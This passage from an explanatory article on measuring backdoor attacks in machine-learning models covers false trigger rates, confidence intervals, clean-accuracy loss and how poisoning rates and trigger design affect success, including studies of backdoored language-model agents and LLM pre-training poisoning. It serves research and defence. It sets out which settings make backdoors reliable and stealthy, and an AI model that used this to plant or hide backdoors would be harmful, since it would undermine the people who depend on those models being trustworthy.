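The clean model's rates stay near 6%, so the backdoor is real. But two of the fragments work almost as well as the full sentence, and a reviewer could easily trigger the backdoor by accident. To find out why, the team examined the model's attention scores, the weights it places on each word when forming its final answer. In the backdoored model, these scores were concentrated on the trigger sentence, and the total for the trigger words stayed large when only part of the sentence was present.

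To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues defined the false trigger rate (FTR), which they call the false triggered rate. A fragment's FTR is the ASR when that fragment is added instead of the full trigger sentence. They added each fragment to every non-target test input because too few reviews naturally contain such phrases to give a reliable rate. They defined a trigger's overall FTR as the average over the fragments that people might plausibly write, and used five fragments per trigger.

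For whole-sentence triggers, the average FTR was 63.85% on IMDB, 55.23% and 72.02% on two other sets of reviews, and 88.00% and 99.23% on two sets of toxic comments. The result depends on which fragments are tested. The three in the table average 75.6%, well above the published 63.85% for IMDB, and a team could get a flatteringly low FTR by choosing fragments that barely resemble the trigger. It therefore helps to list each fragment with its own rate.

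The false trigger rate (FTR) needs a clean-model baseline too. Yang and colleagues also built an attack meant to fire only when three chosen words appear together. Its average FTR on IMDB was 8.35%, but their clean model gave the target label about 6% of the time with similar fragments, so most of that 8.35% is probably ordinary error.

Other papers measure accidental activation on different inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested language-model agents (models that can call outside tools) on 1,000 triggered requests and 5,000 ordinary ones. Single-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the ordinary requests, and triggers of two or more words fired on 0.3% or less, while the ASR stayed above 94%. These rates are far below those for film reviews, but most ordinary requests contain nothing close to the trigger. The umbrella videos of Zhao and colleagues were a harder test than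 random footage because the umbrella was present but in the wrong position. The same model could have an FTR of 1% on ordinary inputs and 60% on near misses.

Even a low false trigger rate on ordinary inputs can produce many accidental activations. If an agent receives 10,000 requests and the attacker sent ten of them, a false trigger rate of 1% produces about 100 accidental activations, while the attacker can cause at most ten. The model's owner would probably notice the backdoor because of the accidental activations first.

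### Repeating the measurement

An ASR measured on a limited number of inputs is an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of triggered inputs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 95 hits in 100, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 hits in 1,000, it runs from about 93% to 96%. Both experiments have an ASR of 95%, but only the second supports the claim that the rate is above 90%. At an observed rate of 95%, about 140 inputs are enough to put the lower end of the interval above 90%.

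The Wilson method suits backdoor experiments because it still works when the success rate is near 100%. For 100 hits in 100 trials, the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the attack could never fail, while the Wilson method gives 96% to 100%.

Both intervals treat the model as fixed and the test inputs as a random sample, so they estimate how that one trained model would do on more inputs of the same kind. But a claim about an attack usually covers models that haven't been trained yet. A number called the seed determines a training run's initial random weights and the order of its examples, and a model may learn the backdoor with one seed but not with another. Adding test inputs narrows the interval but doesn't measure this variation between runs.

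The digit-multiplication task described earlier is an extreme example of variation between runs, since the patch almost always worked in some runs and almost never in others. Any single run would have produced a narrow Wilson interval that excluded the five-run mean of 59.9%. An interval for that mean, calculated in the usual way, extends from below 0% to above 100%. When runs split like this, the evaluator should list the result of each one.

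*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports that the label-only attack scored 99.73 ± 0.15% over three seeds with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, close to the published 99.8%. With a small patch in the corner as the trigger, a single rerun scored 32.4%, against the published 99.9%. For 1,000 test pictures, the Wilson interval around 32.4% is roughly 30% to 35%, so the choice of test pictures can't explain the gap. The seed or some difference in the set-up might explain it, but one run isn't enough to tell which. Clean accuracy was 89.94%, almost the same as the published 89.91%, so it didn't reveal the problem.

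Three seeds are still few. If an attack succeeds in all three runs, the Wilson interval for the share of runs in which it would succeed goes down to 44%, and five successes in five runs raise that lower end to only 57%. The clean model also needs retraining with several seeds, especially when the gain over the baseline is small. On a test set of 500 posts, the 1.49 points that poisoning added to the poetry attack would amount to seven or eight posts, and a different seed for either model might erase that gain.

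Results also vary with the choice of trigger. Shen, He and colleagues tried four patterns on their image models. The coloured pattern that scored 0% on CIFAR-10 reached 62.74% on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, where a plain white square reached only 7.19%. If a team tries several triggers and reports the best, some of that trigger's lead may be due to luck. Choosing the trigger on one set of runs and measuring its ASR on new ones removes this bias.

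The success rate can also vary widely between class pairs, as it does for the *Sleeper Agent* attack on image classifiers. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* attacks four of the 90 possible pairs and explains that three were among the four that gave a stealthy attacker the most room, while the fourth gave none. This selection is reasonable for testing a defence at both extremes, but an average over those four pairs wouldn't estimate the rate for the other 86. To estimate that rate, the evaluator would have to draw pairs at random and measure a separate clean-model baseline for each.

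## Measuring the loss of clean accuracy

The controls above don't measure how a backdoored model performs on ordinary inputs. The attacker cares about this because, as in the *BadNets* scenario, the owner may reject a model that scores poorly on clean data. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat clean accuracy as a measure of the attack's stealth "at the model level". To imitate an owner who has clean data, they keep the version of the model from each training run that scores best on a clean development set.

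### A perfect ASR from a useless model

The useless model mentioned earlier answers "bird" to every picture. On a balanced test of 1,000 pictures in ten classes, it classifies all 900 patched pictures from the other classes as birds, so its ASR is 100%. Without the patch, it gets only the 100 real birds right, so its clean accuracy is 10%. If a clean model scores 95%, the loss of clean accuracy is 85 points. Comparing the model's ASR with the clean-model baseline wouldn't reveal this problem, because a clean model classifies few patched pictures from other classes as birds, so the attack would still look excellent.

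Real attacks can approach this extreme. In *BAPLe*, the predecessor of *BAPLe++*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that sorts microscope pictures into nine tissue types. Their trigger combined a small patch with faint noise. At the standard noise strength, the ASR was 99.9% and clean accuracy was 91.3%. With noise 16 times as strong, the ASR was 100% but clean accuracy fell to 36.7%. The clean test pictures contained no noise, so the loss probably came from the prompt, which the attack had trained together with the noise.

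On an unbalanced test set, even a model that gives every input the same label can have high clean accuracy. If 950 of 1,000 chest X-rays are healthy and the target class is "healthy", a model that always answers "healthy" has 95% clean accuracy and 100% ASR. Measuring accuracy on each class reveals this failure, because the model scores 100% on healthy X-rays and 0% on the rest.

### Choosing the comparison model

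The clean-accuracy loss is a difference between two models on the same clean test set:

$$\text{loss} = \text{Acc}(f_c) - \text{Acc}(f_b)$$

Here *f*꜀ is the clean model and *f*ᵦ the backdoored one. A negative loss means that the backdoored model did better.

The evaluator can reuse the clean-model baseline here if it was trained with the same settings as the backdoored model and on the same examples, with the altered ones restored to their original form. If the evaluator deletes the altered examples instead, the clean model learns from less data and the loss of accuracy will look too small. Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings for some of their digit attacks to get the training error to converge. A clean model trained with the original settings would then differ from the backdoored one in its settings as well as its data.

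A result from Hanif and colleagues shows how much the choice of clean baseline can matter. They trained clean versions of MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, on the MIMIC dataset. Fine-tuning the whole model gave an accuracy of 35.9%, and learning a prompt while the model stayed frozen gave 58.5%. The backdoored prompt scored 47.2%. The right comparison is with the clean prompt, which gives a loss of 11.3 points. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the backdoored prompt would appear to gain 11.3 points.

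A model's owner seldom has a version trained without the backdoor to compare it with. Gu and colleagues suggest that a customer might set the minimum accuracy from knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house or a service agreement. Such a threshold can miss a real loss. If the customer requires 85%, a model whose accuracy the backdoor has lowered from 92% to 87% still passes.

The abbreviation CAD has different meanings in different papers, so readers need to check its definition before comparing losses. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software platform for testing attacks and defences, uses it for "clean accuracy drop", the loss defined above, and also for the accuracy lost when a defence is applied. *BAPLe++* uses it for "clean accuracy difference", which compares a model's own backdoored prompt with one transferred from another model.

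### How small a loss can a test detect?

If an evaluator measures the two accuracies on separate samples of *n* inputs each, the 95% margin of error for their difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_c(1-a_c)}{n}+\frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n}}$$

where *a*꜀ and *a*ᵦ are the accuracies of the clean and backdoored models. With both near 90%, the margins are:

| Test inputs per model | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|
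| 500 | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points |

With 1,000 inputs, the measured accuracy of two equally accurate models could differ by up to about 2.6 percentage points by chance. Reducing this margin to one point would require about 7,000 inputs. The four test sets that Gupta and colleagues used contain between 500 and 2,000 texts.

Running both models on the same inputs usually gives a more precise answer. Most test pictures are easy for both models or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. Only the inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong matter. If the clean model alone is right on *u* inputs and the backdoored model alone on *v*, the loss and its 95% interval are

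$$\frac{u-v}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the clean model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the backdoored one 885, a loss of 1.5 points. If we treat these results as separate samples, the interval for the loss runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so there may have been no loss. Now suppose we tested both models on the same 1,000 pictures, and 20 were classified correctly only by the clean model and 5 only by the backdoored one. The paired interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 points, so the loss is probably real.

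The benefit shrinks as the models disagree more. If 65 pictures were classified correctly only by the clean model and 50 only by the backdoored one, the loss would still be 1.5 points, but the interval would run from −0.6 to 3.6. Readers can't calculate this interval from the two accuracies alone, so it helps to publish *u* and *v* as well.

As with the ASR, neither interval covers the variation between training runs. A loss smaller than the usual difference between two clean models is not evidence that the backdoor reduced accuracy. In the digit attacks of Gu and colleagues, some backdoored models had error rates up to 0.05 points below the clean model's. A backdoor is unlikely to help a model classify clean digits, so these improvements were probably due to chance.

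### Damage to a single class

A small average loss can hide a large loss in one class. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers as triggers in their attack on stop signs and reported accuracy separately for each kind of clean sign.

| Clean signs | Clean model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed limit | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
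| Warning | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class of all three attacks, fell every time. With the bomb sticker, it fell by 12 points while the average fell by 2.9. With the flower, it fell by 3.6 points while the average rose slightly. One possible reason is that the poisoned training data contained stop signs labelled as speed limits, which made the class harder to learn. An owner who looked only at the averages might accept all three models, but the drop on speed-limit signs would be a reason to investigate further.

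Per-class results need larger test sets. If 1,000 test pictures are spread evenly over ten classes, each class's accuracy is measured on only 100, and the margin of error for the difference between two accuracies near 90% grows from 2.6 points to about 8.3. With ten classes, one may well show a sizeable drop by chance. A drop that recurs in the same class across several attacks or training runs, as it did here, is better evidence of a real loss.

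### Twelve backdoored prompts

Before measuring transfer, Khan and colleagues tested each backdoored prompt on the medical model it was made for. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP classified chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet classified microscope images of tissue. The losses below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Dataset | Clean prompt | Backdoored prompt | Loss (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
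| MedCLIP | COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 0.9 | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | −0.7 | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 11.3 | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 0.2 | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | −5.4 | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | −1.7 | 99.6% |
| PLIP | Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 3.0 | 98.2% |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | −2.3 | 96.4% |
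| PLIP | DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 1.8 | 96.8% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 0.6 | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 1.9 | 90.5% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 0.3 | 82.0% |

The ASR is above 90% in 11 of the 12 pairs. In ten of them, clean accuracy changes by no more than three points in either direction. The mean loss is 0.8 points, which obscures MedCLIP's loss of 11.3 points on MIMIC.

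The two accuracy columns come from different experiments. Khan and colleagues took the clean figures from the earlier *BAPLe* paper and reran the attack in their own set-up, so part of any gap may not be caused by the backdoor. For PLIP on Kather, the earlier paper's backdoored prompts for the nine possible target classes had a mean clean accuracy of 91.6%, slightly above the clean prompt's 90.8%. In the rerun the mean was 87.8%, so the apparent loss of 3.0 points could come entirely from the change of set-up. Each prompt was also trained on only 32 randomly chosen images per class, and a different draw could change the accuracy, which may be why BioMedCLIP seems to gain 5.4 points on RSNA18.

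The change of set-up can't explain the fall on MIMIC, because Hanif and colleagues report the same drop from 58.5% to 47.2% within their own experiments. Khan and colleagues also attribute part of the drop to the attack. However, the rerun's accuracy and ASR for this pair match the earlier ones to three decimal places, so it may not be an independent measurement and adds little confirmation. Three older attacks that Hanif and colleagues adapted to prompts kept clean accuracy between 55.9% and 58.7% on the same pair, but none had an ASR above 29.2%.

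On MIMIC, the backdoored MedCLIP prompt has a clean accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 35.1% for a clean BioMedCLIP prompt. A hospital comparing the two might well choose the backdoored prompt, even though the backdoor reduced its accuracy.

### Two numbers or a curve

An attacker can often trade clean accuracy for a higher ASR, or the reverse. Pang and colleagues object that one value of each doesn't describe this trade-off. Suppose attack A has a 95% ASR and loses one point of clean accuracy, while attack B has a 99% ASR and loses three. B might be the stronger attack, or its designers might have accepted a larger loss. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the two ASRs at the same loss, which requires several measurements of each attack.

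Hanif and colleagues provide such a series for PLIP on Kather, where the clean prompt scores 90.8%. They changed only the poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 58.6% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 71.9% |
| 3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 84.7% | 100.0% |

As the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 5%, the ASR rises by 41 points with no visible loss of clean accuracy. From 10% to 30%, clean accuracy falls by 5.5 points while the ASR barely rises. The attack would therefore look damaging in a paper that tested only the 30% rate and weak in one that tested only 1%. Clean accuracy also varies by about a point at the lower rates, so differences of that size shouldn't decide which setting is best.

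Pang and colleagues plotted ASR against the loss of clean accuracy for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they varied the share of triggered examples in the training data while keeping the loss within three points. They rescaled both ASR and the loss to a range of 0 to 1. All seven curves rose steeply at first, so a small loss of clean accuracy came with a large gain in ASR.

The rescaling makes the curves' shapes easy to compare but hides the size of the changes in ASR and clean accuracy. An attack that raises ASR from 20% to 100% and loses three points of clean accuracy can have the same curve as one that raises ASR from 90% to 92% and loses 0.1 points. Pang and colleagues also summarise each curve by the area under it and interpret a smaller area as a stronger trade-off. But with ASR on the vertical axis and loss on the horizontal axis, a curve that rises early has a larger area.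 The original percentages are safer to compare than the areas.

### Models that write or draw

Language models and image generators have no single clean accuracy, so the evaluator has to choose a measure of ordinary quality. As with accuracy, the evaluator then compares a clean model with a backdoored one on the same untriggered prompts, using the same settings for any random choices.

For language models, a common measure is perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts ordinary text:

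$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a rise after poisoning indicates damage. The perplexities of two models are comparable only if both models split the text into tokens the same way.

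Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it can stay almost the same while the model gets worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Evaluators therefore add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that answers 62% of exam questions correctly before poisoning and 61% after has lost one point on that benchmark, and this loss is subject to sampling error just as a classifier's is. A score on one benchmark is weak evidence about other abilities. The refusal rate that Makhlouf and colleagues called "clean accuracy" should be reported with these scores because it can't replace them.

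Some tasks need measures other than accuracy. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) attacked sentiment classification, translation and name recognition in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*. Per-word accuracy is misleading for name recognition because most words aren't names, so a model that never finds one would still score well. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names found. For translation, evaluators commonly count how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation.

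Researchers often measure an image generator's clean performance with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts generated and real pictures into lists of numbers, and the FID measures how far apart the two distributions are, so a lower value is better. The FID can detect blurred or repetitive output, but a generator could draw excellent pictures that ignore the prompt and still get a good FID. A separate score for how well each picture matches its prompt detects that failure.

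### Why a small loss doesn't make a backdoor undetectable

Clean accuracy measures how well a backdoor escapes detection when the model is tested on clean data, but other checks may find it. Pang and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 whose backdoored models had clean accuracies between 95.0% and 95.5%, compared with 95.4% for the clean model. The attacks were almost indistinguishable by clean accuracy, but those with a higher ASR were more likely to be caught by defences that screen inputs for triggers while the model is running.

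Accuracy also doesn't measure the model's confidence. If a backdoored model gives the right class a probability of 60% and a clean model gives it 95%, both predictions count as correct. Pang and colleagues therefore also record the average confidence in the true class on clean inputs.

The poisoned training data may reveal an attack even when the model's clean accuracy is unaffected. Separately from clean accuracy, Gupta and colleagues assess how natural their altered texts read, how suspicious they look among clean examples, how close they stay to the original meaning and whether the label still fits.

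Huang and colleagues describe an attack that should in theory cause no loss of clean accuracy. It changes a language model's tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens, but not the model's weights. The model processes text without a trigger word exactly as before, so no test on such text can find the backdoor. But anyone who compares the tokenizer's dictionary with the original file can find the change without running the model.

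## What success rates above ninety percent depend on

A backdoored model can keep its clean accuracy and still respond to the trigger almost every time. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) note that widely studied attacks often have reported success rates above 90%. One reason is that a trigger such as the bird patch is easy to learn, because it is the only feature all the poisoned pictures share. The test is also easy, because the evaluator stamps the same patch on new pictures. Schneider and colleagues cite a similar view from Khaddaj and others, who argue that poisoning adds a feature to the dataset and that a model acquires the backdoor by learning that feature.

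High success rates also depend on the settings researchers choose, such as the share of training data they poison. A 2023 survey by Abad and colleagues lists the settings of 19 earlier papers. Of the 18 that give a poisoning rate, 14 include a rate of 10% or more, although some of these rates may be shares of a single class rather than the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 images. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker could poison more than 0.15% of some datasets collected from the web. That figure isn't an upper limit, but it is far below 10%.

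### Size, position and colour

Abad and colleagues kept the poisoning rate between 0.5% and 2% and varied the trigger. They used four image classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet). Each classifier had been pretrained on other images, and the team retrained only part of it on the poisoned data. The main trigger was a black, white or green square in a corner or the middle of the image, with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's. The team ran every combination five times and reported training 11,120 backdoored models.

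Trigger size affected ASR more than the poisoning rate did. On MNIST, AlexNet's ASR stayed around 10% with the two smaller squares and rose as high as 80% with the largest. In another setting, with 1% of the data poisoned, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. An 8% square has four times the area of a 4% square but still covers only 0.64% of the image. Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, also found that larger triggers worked better in almost all cases, for images, text and sound. Koffas co-authored the 2023 survey, so the two results don't come from fully independent teams.

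An ASR of "around 10%" in these experiments probably means that no backdoor formed. The survey's formula divides by all triggered pictures, including those from the target class. With ten balanced classes, a trigger that did nothing would therefore score about 10%. With TinyImageNet's 200 classes it would score 0.5%, and the failed attacks on that dataset do score around 0%.

No position or colour worked best everywhere. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smaller squares usually failed in the middle of the picture, where they overlapped the digit or object. On TinyImageNet, the middle was the only position that worked well. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre, but that doesn't obviously explain why the corners failed. Black squares did poorly in the corners of MNIST pictures, where the background is already black.

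The colour of a small trigger could greatly affect the ASR. For GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the smallest square had an ASR of 10% when it was black and almost 90% when it was white. The two squares were in different corners, but the choice of corner made no noticeable difference in other CIFAR-10 results.

The model must also be able to learn the trigger. When Abad and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the ASR was nearly zero. The frozen layers may have carried too little information about the square for the last layer to link it to the target class. The backdoor began to form once the team retrained all the fully connected layers, which turn image features into a prediction. The survey concludes that backdoors are easier to plant in a model trained from scratch. However, the main experiments all started from pre-trained models, so the AlexNet test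 supports only the narrower claim that more trainable layers help.

The survey also concludes that larger models are more vulnerable, because VGG was usually the easiest to attack and AlexNet the hardest. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from four architectures that differ in many ways besides size. The team itself suspects that AlexNet's resistance is related to its dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training.

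Triggers that are hard to see needed more poisoned data. With 2% of the data poisoned, the plain square reached a 99% success rate. SSBA, which adds a faint pattern computed separately for each picture, reached at most 90%, and WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, reached 59%. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA and WaNet reached at most 50% and 12%, respectively.

### A trigger for every class

Schneider and colleagues first tested their many-to-many backdoor on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Attacks with one target often poison hundreds of pictures for it, and repeating this for every class would require poisoning over 10% of the dataset. The many-to-many attack gives each class its own grid of 30 black and white squares, which covers 3.8% of the picture. Related classes get similar grids, so a poisoned picture for one class also helps the model learn the grids of related classes. A second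 version blends a two-coloured grid over the whole picture.

The baseline attacks give each class a random grid unrelated to the other classes' grids. The attacked model was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, trained from scratch on the poisoned data. The rates below are means over all 1,000 target classes.

| Poisoned images | Per class | Patch | Patch baseline | Blended | Blended baseline |
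|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

A success rate of 0.1% means the triggers have no effect. Each picture then keeps the same predicted class whichever grid it carries, so it counts as a hit for only one of the 1,000 targets.

The patch baseline's success rate jumps from 2.1% to 100% between 5,000 and 8,000 poisoned images because more poison lets the model learn the random grids sooner, before training stops. In one comparison, the model learned them only after about 70 passes through the training data, when it had begun to overfit, fitting its training images at the expense of new ones. Developers often use early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out images stops improving, so the model may never learn the grids.

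The model learned the related grids gradually throughout training, so Schneider and colleagues argue that stopping early enough to prevent this backdoor would also greatly reduce clean accuracy. For attacks like the baseline, however, two teams could train on identical poisoned data and report success rates near 0% and near 100% because one trained for longer.

With 8,000 poisoned images, the simple baseline beat the more elaborate attack. Thirty squares were too few to give every class a distinct grid, because the grids encode features that related classes share. A longer code would remove this limit but require more poisoned images.

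Mean ASRs also obscure large differences between classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the mean across classes was 81.0% and the median was 98%. At least half of the classes therefore had an ASR of 98% or higher, while the weaker half averaged only about 63%. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median rose to 100%, but at least one class still had an ASR of zero.

To test how much poisoning one class helps the attack on another, Schneider and colleagues placed a single poisoned picture in each of 100 classes and added increasing amounts of poison to the other 900. The mean ASR for the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%. When the extra poison went into only 100 other classes, with 4,600 poisoned pictures in total, the ASR was still 67.7%. Poisoning other classes didn't raise the baseline's ASR. Finding only one suspicious picture in a class therefore doesn't show that the class is safe.

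Schneider and colleagues then used 12,000 poisoned images on larger datasets, with a deeper classifier, ResNet-101. The shares in the table follow from the dataset sizes.

| Classes | Poisoned images per class | Share of dataset | Related grids | Random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

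The baseline again either worked almost perfectly or failed. The related grids' success rates fell more gradually, but the paper's claim to control models with up to 6,000 classes is generous, since the average trigger worked only 47.31% of the time.

Clean accuracy did not reveal the attack. The unpoisoned ResNet-18 scored 68.49% on ImageNet-1K, and the twelve poisoned ones scored between 68.51% and 69.78%. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved all twelve, so the single clean run probably scored lower than usual. Four defences, given 1% of the clean data, lowered the patch attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. Fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean data to remove the 2,000-image backdoor completely.

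### Fainter triggers for every class

*IU* tries to make the triggers for the same kind of attack unnoticeable to people. It compares its results with the blended version of the earlier attack and does far better at low poisoning rates, but including the patch version changes that conclusion. All three columns are for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K.

| Poisoning rate | *IU* | Earlier attack, blended | Earlier attack, patch |
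|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 0.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 74.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 95.7% |

The older patch has the highest ASR in every row, but it is visible in poisoned images, so the advance is in stealth. *IU*'s abstract reports an ASR of "up to 91.3%" with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%. In the detailed results, the ASR is 72.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and reaches 91.3% at 0.62%.

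Making the trigger less visible also lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Visibility is measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the altered picture is closer to the original. The ratio was about 19 decibels for the blended triggers and between 26 and 34 for the new ones. As the required ratio rose from 26 to 34 decibels, with everything else fixed, the ASR fell from 93.1% to 82.0%.

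The attack optimised its triggers on an unpoisoned ResNet-18, the same architecture as the main victim. *IU* does not report how often those triggers succeed against a clean model, so it does not show how much of the success came from the poison.

The attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where poisoning eight pictures per class (0.16% of the data) gave an ASR of 23.3%, compared with 93.8% for eight pictures per class on ImageNet-1K. According to the paper, the triggers reinforce one another, and ten classes provide too few of them. Adding classes can make each poisoned picture more useful when the grids are related, but with random grids it only divides the poisoned pictures among more classes.

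### The same attacks under common conditions

Because so many settings affect the success rate, two published rates seldom allow a fair comparison of two attacks. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* by rerunning attacks in one framework. The two backdoor attacks among them were both clean-label. One was the attack by Turner and colleagues described earlier, and the other keeps the trigger out of the training images.

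The team first recreated each attack's original set-up in 100 trials, with the model and classes chosen at random. Many earlier experiments had used a single set of initial weights or a single target picture. The first attack succeeded in 86% of trials and the hidden-trigger attack in 69%. The published margins of error match those expected from 100 yes-or-no results, so each trial seems to have tested one triggered picture. If so, the 95% Wilson interval for the 86% rate is about 78% to 91%.

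Schwarzschild and colleagues next changed one condition at a time. The hidden-trigger attack, originally tested on a modified AlexNet, had a success rate as low as 18% against a ResNet-18. Randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures greatly weakened every attack. So did limiting the attacker's change to each pixel to 8 brightness levels out of 255, half the limit both backdoor attacks had used.

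AlexNet was the easier model to attack in that comparison but the hardest in the 2023 survey. The attacks and training methods differed, so neither result shows that an architecture is robust in general. To show that one model resists backdoors better than another, a study has to use the same attack, labelling regime and training schedule on both.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks and defences under common conditions on a much larger scale. The first edition had 8 attacks and 9 defences, and the 2024 edition has 20 attacks and 32 defences. It covers four datasets, four models and five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. Anyone can download the trained models and check a result without repeating the training.

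Wu and colleagues' benchmark leaves out methods that have too many settings or give unstable results when rerun with the same settings. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but its average success rates are probably higher than they would be for all published attacks, because the least repeatable ones are missing. The averages also depend partly on which pairings the team ran, since the 11,492 it tested are less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible.

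Wu and colleagues separate attackers who can only alter the training data from those who also control the training. They list WaNet among the attacks that rely on controlling the training, but the 2023 survey assumes an attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train. This difference may explain part of WaNet's poor showing in the survey. An ASR above 90% is more impressive when the attacker only supplies data, because an attacker who controls the training can keep adjusting it until the ASR is high.

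A backdoor with a low ASR can still matter, because an attacker may need only one success and defences tested only on strong attacks may miss it. Riaz and Yu found that four defences that caught ordinary backdoors classed deliberately weakened versions as clean.

### Percentages and counts

Most papers express the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that this measure isn't useful for comparisons, because an attack with a fixed percentage can succeed or fail depending on the size of the dataset. The random grids of Schneider and colleagues had very different success rates at nearly the same percentage. With 0.39% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 2.1% on 1,000 classes, and with 0.40% it was 99.98% on 2,000 classes. The first dataset had five poisoned pictures per class and the second had six. The extra picture may not account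 for the whole difference, since the second experiment also used a deeper model and more than twice as much data.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments up to that time on poisoning pre-training, the stage in which a language model first learns from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

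Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. At 0.1%, the attacker would need 6 million poisoned tokens for the smallest dataset and 260 million for the largest, which few attackers could supply. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the larger dataset takes no extra work to poison, and the poisoning rate falls by a factor of about 43. An evaluator who tested only a fixed percentage could therefore greatly overestimate how much poisoned text a large model requires.

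In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues gave larger models more text, in the proportion thought to make the best use of computing power. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, as Abad and colleagues suspect for image classifiers, and this could offset the dilution of the poison by the extra text. A small model trained on a very large dataset might therefore behave differently. Souly and colleagues did vary the ratio of poisoned to clean data separately, but in smaller experiments.

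A fixed number of poisoned images also becomes less effective as the number of target classes grows. In the experiments with related grids, the ASR fell from 99.73% to 47.31% as the number of classes tripled, although the attacker always had 12,000 poisoned images. Poisoning budgets are therefore easiest to compare across papers that report the number of poisoned examples, the number for each target and the size of the training set.

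## Designing a transfer test

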